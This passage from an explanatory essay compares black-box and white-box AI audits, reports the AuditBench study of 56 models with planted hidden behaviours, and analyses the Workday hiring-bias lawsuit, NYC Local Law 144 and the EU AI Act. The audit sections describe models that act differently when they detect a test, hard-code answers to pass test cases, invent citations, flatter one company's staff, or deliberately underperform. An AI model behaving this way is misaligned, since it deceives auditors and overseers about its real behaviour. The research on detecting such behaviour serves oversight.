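All these tools require white-box access. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents tools that let anyone draw attribution graphs for popular models with published parameters, but outsiders can't use them on Claude, whose parameters are secret. Whether the law should give auditors that kind of access depends on how much it would add to ordinary testing.

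Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. They argue for white-box access partly because it lets auditors read a model's internals, though they admit this is still hard to do thoroughly for large models. White-box access also lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, instead of guessing, and train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that its developers tried to remove comes back.

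Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum because it tests the real system. They write that a company's recruiters could hide their preferences during an audit, whereas the results of querying a model are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behavior in practice.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found signs in its activations that it sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so. These signs were more common in tests than in real use, as expected if they were genuine, but there is no known answer to check them against. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its answers to an auditor will give too favorable a picture.

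The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur want auditors to treat an audit as a statistical test when deciding whether they need more access. The auditor starts with a presumption, for instance that a screener complies with the law, and sets an acceptable risk of a false accusation. If queries can't provide enough evidence to overturn the presumption, the auditor has grounds to ask for more access. Casper and colleagues propose ways to grant that access without leaking a company's secrets. Auditors could run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the parameters, or work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

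### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to a model's internals improves an audit, which neither paper above did. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models. One model, for instance, favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations about AI safety. Each behavior appears in four models, which the researchers trained in different ways. None of the models readily discloses its behavior.

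The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every configuration, or 11,648 times in all. The table gives the overall success rates that they report for individual tools:

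| Tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Giving the model raw text to continue, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
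| Pushing the activations toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, although they need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and passed the results to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than plain chat, with success rates of about 35%.

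Five tools used the model's internals. The most helpful were activation oracles and a second way of pushing the activations, based on prompts that draw out confessions. Each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into readable features much like those in attribution graphs, helped little overall. In the group of models where internal tools worked best, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In another group they made almost no difference, and in the other two they lowered it by about four points.

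In one case, internal tools helped the agent discover that a model was skeptical of AI regulation, a view it expressed only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With plain chat, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

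Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent found this by having the model write users' messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different companies. No internal tool helped. The autoencoder and the oracle probably missed the behavior because they were applied to activations from 50 general questions. A model produces activations only for the inputs it is given, so an auditor with complete access may still find no trace of a rule about Anthropic if none of the inputs mention Anthropic.

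### Evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often neglected its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

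Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and it spent many of those questions on problems Petri had flagged. Pushing a model toward honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

Even relevant evidence did not always lead the agent to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's plain-language summaries described how another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

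The researchers conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the technique behind it, though the setup may matter less as agents become more capable. The internal tools' low scores may therefore partly reflect the small model that was using them, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that agents using the team's text descriptions were better than agents with other tools at finding the cause of a fault deliberately planted in another model, even without that model's training data.

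The best score needs qualification. Raw-text prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, perhaps because the prompts led the models to reproduce similar text. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. All the main results come from versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers note that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

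AuditBench supports Cen and Alur on finding hidden behaviors, because well-designed queries did more than today's tools for reading internals. It is a weaker test of Casper and colleagues' position, since it did not include gradient searches or further training. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier contest in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the results can't show whether inside access would help an auditor find evidence that a model has none, which is one of several advantages Casper and colleagues claim for such access.

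## The Workday lawsuit: who can obtain the outputs, the data and the code

Anthropic's researchers could look inside Claude because Anthropic owns it, but rejected job applicants in the US may have to sue to get evidence about the software that assessed them. *Mobley v. Workday* began in February 2023 and is still undecided. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes it as the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. Much of the dispute has been over who holds the evidence and who has to hand it over.

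### More than 100 rejections

Workday sells software that companies use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and was rejected every time. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) gives an example from his complaint, in which he applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

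Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. That July, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let his disparate impact claims proceed. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it seems neutral but disproportionately harms a legally protected group, such as people over 40. Mobley has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity, but he doesn't have to prove what the developers intended. This legal theory suits black-box models fairly well because much of the evidence can come from their outputs.

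Lin found it plausible that the algorithms had rejected Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of the rejections and his claim that Workday's tools rely on biased training data. Plausibility is easy to show at that stage, because the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

The rejections alone are weak evidence of discrimination. If a candidate has a 1% chance of getting each job and the decisions are independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, even without discrimination. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that software sent it, but doesn't show what kind, because the four-line job screener described earlier would have been just as fast as a neural network. To show discrimination, Mobley needs to know how the same tools treated other people.

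In April 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, filed a brief supporting Mobley and arguing that Workday could be liable. A year later, President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue, but the plaintiffs have to find the evidence without the government's help.

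Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin ruled against the company on this and in July 2026 refused to let it appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still disagree with her.

### Three features and 15,000 people

The plaintiffs are challenging three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares the two, and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job. Fetch searches for people who might suit an open job, including past applicants, and suggests them to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

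Employers decide whether to turn these features on, and applicants usually can't tell whether they are on. Fetch is especially hard to notice because someone it leaves out gets no rejection email and may never learn that the job existed.

A feature can disadvantage older people even if age is not an input. The plaintiffs claim Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If that were true and a company's staff were mostly young, a model might learn to favor skills that are common among recent graduates. Workday denies training its AI this way and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

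In June 2026, Lin allowed a claim that Workday's software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. The four-line screener rejected people for such gaps, but its code would not show how many of them had been out of work because of illness.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The proposed group was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". More than 15,000 people have joined.

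Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the group had no members. Lin pointed out that the company's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She also rejected the argument that applicants' different qualifications and employers' different practices made a group case impossible, because the main question, whether the system put applicants over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for all of them.

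Her order did not find that the system had done so. Certification at this stage only lets the plaintiffs notify other people who might want to join. To send those notices, someone had to work out which employers had used the features. According to HR Dive, Workday said revealing its customers could hurt its business, and Lin had it give a list of employers to an administrator.

### What the plaintiffs asked for

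Before a trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through discovery. In May 2025, the plaintiffs asked for data showing the groups that people belonged to in bias tests of Workday's models. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). Testers can't compare how a model treats different groups without knowing who belongs to each, although they can sometimes guess, for example from first names.

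The plaintiffs also asked for documents about how Workday develops its services. Beeler did not rule on this request, because the two sides disagreed about whether they had first tried to settle it themselves. She asked for further arguments about Workday's internal tests and its customers' data, but the plaintiffs' lawyers never filed theirs.

Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (January 2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a customer list the previous October but had not sent any subpoenas to employers. The plaintiffs therefore lacked some evidence that nobody had refused to give them.

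They tried again that spring, and Beeler's order of May 29, 2026 dealt with three kinds of evidence.

Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protects the data, code and results of Workday's tests for bias. Workday had said that its lawyers chose the data, that the purpose of the tests was to get legal advice, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. The plaintiffs objected that privilege covers conversations with lawyers, not facts. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defense lawyers, Beeler relied on an earlier case, which held that raw data isn't privileged but that a lawyer's choices about what to collect and how to analyze it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking.

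The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its tests in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because the company had mentioned only that the tests existed. A few weeks later, Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The plaintiffs can't check that statement against the results. But Houston Harbaugh warns that a company may lose the privilege if it uses favorable results to defend itself in court, so Workday can't easily rely on the tests while keeping them secret.

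**Customers' data about applicants** is the most useful evidence for a disparate-impact claim, because it could show who applied and what happened to them. A company has to hand over only what it possesses or controls. Workday stores the data, but under its contracts the employers own it (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). One clause lets Workday release the data under a court order. Beeler held that this was not control, because Workday had no right to demand the data from its customers whenever it liked.

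The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead. But Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some subpoenaed employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to reach an agreement.

**Workday's own workforce reports.** Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so Beeler ordered it to produce its federal reports on the makeup of its staff, along with records of its compliance as a federal contractor. She considered them relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities. The standard report, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. It doesn't count rejected applicants or give anyone's age, so it can't show how often the tools favored younger people.

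Lin upheld the order in June. An article summarized by PYMNTS says that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, but this conflicts with the law firms' more detailed accounts of the ruling.

The privileged code was for running the tests and was separate from the code of the three features. Neither of Beeler's orders decided whether the plaintiffs could examine the features' source code, training data or parameters. The training data could settle the dispute over whether Workday learns from employers' existing staff. The parameters would be harder to interpret, but an expert allowed to run the features could submit the same résumé with different graduation years, much as researchers have done with names. This would show whether a clue to age changes a rating, but not what employers did with the rating.

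### What each side has told the judge

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering claims of race, sex and disability discrimination as well as age discrimination. In a class action, unlike a collective action, people are normally included unless they opt out. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, relays a Reuters report on some of the plaintiffs' arguments. They say that quick rejections point to automated screening and that Morehouse, the historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have revealed his race. They also cite a Workday witness who said that Workday Recruiting handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

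The Morehouse argument is plausible in principle. Karvonen and Marks found that naming Morehouse or another historically Black college changed the decisions of two open language models, but in the candidate's favor. Their result doesn't show whether Workday's features respond to a college's name or, if they do, in which direction.

Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the class action and one asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both. These are the company's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them:

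- Employers' recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, and Workday "made none of the decisions" at issue.
- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately.
- For most of the people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that any of the features ever scored or ranked them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data obtained in discovery doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes.
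- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point resembles a counterfactual test, since the features were on at some employers and off at others. It weakens any argument that AI must have caused so many rejections, because people were rejected just as steadily without it. But it is poor evidence that the features made no difference. Suppose employers without a feature interview 2% of their older applicants and employers with it interview 1%. The feature may have halved older applicants' chances, yet the share who are rejected or hear nothing is 98% without it and 99% with it. A few hundred reports from people who were nearly always rejected could easily be too few to show that difference.

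A comparison with younger applicants is also missing. If the feature halved everyone's chances, it would have no disparate impact on older people, so the lack of age data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. They might be able to estimate ages from graduation years if employers hand over the résumés. CDF Labor Law notes that Beeler said even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence.

Workday's point about separate configurations has some force too, because figures pooled across employers can mislead. Suppose two employers both treat older and younger applicants alike, but one interviews half of its applicants and the other a tenth:

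| | Interviewed, under 40 | Interviewed, 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Employer B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Both together | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The combined figures look like severe age bias only because more of the older people applied to the stricter employer. Pooling can also hide a real gap. An expert therefore needs separate figures for each employer, and the employers own that data. Workday can fairly say that the plaintiffs haven't produced the evidence, but that is partly because its contracts leave the evidence with hundreds of other companies.

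On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear both sides on whether the plaintiffs can sue as groups, not on whether the tools discriminate. If she breaks up the age collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few could afford to gather and analyze data from many employers for a case about one person's applications.

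### New York City's impact ratio

New York City doesn't wait for applicants to sue. Under Local Law 144, employers must have someone independent carry out the yearly bias audits of their hiring tools, and must publish a summary. The audits look at outputs. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the group selected most often. The result is called the impact ratio:

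```
men:    300 of 1,000 selected = 30%
women:  200 of 1,000 selected = 20%
impact ratio for women = 20 / 30 = 0.67
```

Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. But the published ratio would give a rejected woman a comparison with other applicants, which Mobley still lacks. An audit done to satisfy a regulator is also hard to withhold as privileged legal advice.

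When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss differences near the top. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but 8% of the men and only 2% of the women are in the top 5% of all candidates. The official ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 5%, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

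The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would not have tested Mobley's age claim. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer could argue, as Workday does, that its recruiters make the decisions.

Fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, Mills reports. But the New York state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement of the law in a December 2025 audit. Applicants often don't know an employer used an automated tool, so their complaints can't make up for weak enforcement.

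### What a European inspector can demand

Unlike New York's approach, Article 74 of the EU's AI Act starts with how developers built the system. It gives national regulators full access to the documentation of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, and to the data used to train, validate and test it. Regulators can get the source code only if they give reasons for the request, need the code to check whether the system complies with the Act, and have found that tests and checks based on the data and documentation are not enough.

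This order would make sense for a regulator investigating Workday's features. Documents and data could show whether a model had learned from employers' existing staff, which the source code might not reveal. Researchers found the fault in the hospital risk score this way, by comparing the label with patients' illnesses. With the chest X-ray networks, however, the data showed which shortcuts were available but not which ones the networks used.

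To find that out, a regulator would want to run the model or examine its parameters, but Article 74 doesn't mention parameters. The Act doesn't define "source code", and Annex VII, which covers checks by outside certification bodies, refers separately to "trained models" and their "relevant parameters". A company could therefore argue that source code means only what programmers wrote. A regulator could answer that Article 74 preserves its powers under general EU product law, including the power to demand technical data and access to embedded software. The regulator's reading makes more sense for a trained model, since the source code doesn't contain the rule, but the wording is open to dispute.

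No regulator is likely to test this on a hiring tool soon, because inspectors will have little to check one against until the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind start to apply in December 2027. The Act also requires regulators to protect trade secrets and source code, so an inspection might lead to a hiring tool being fixed without giving rejected applicants any of the evidence they would need to sue. They may, however, have a separate right to an explanation.
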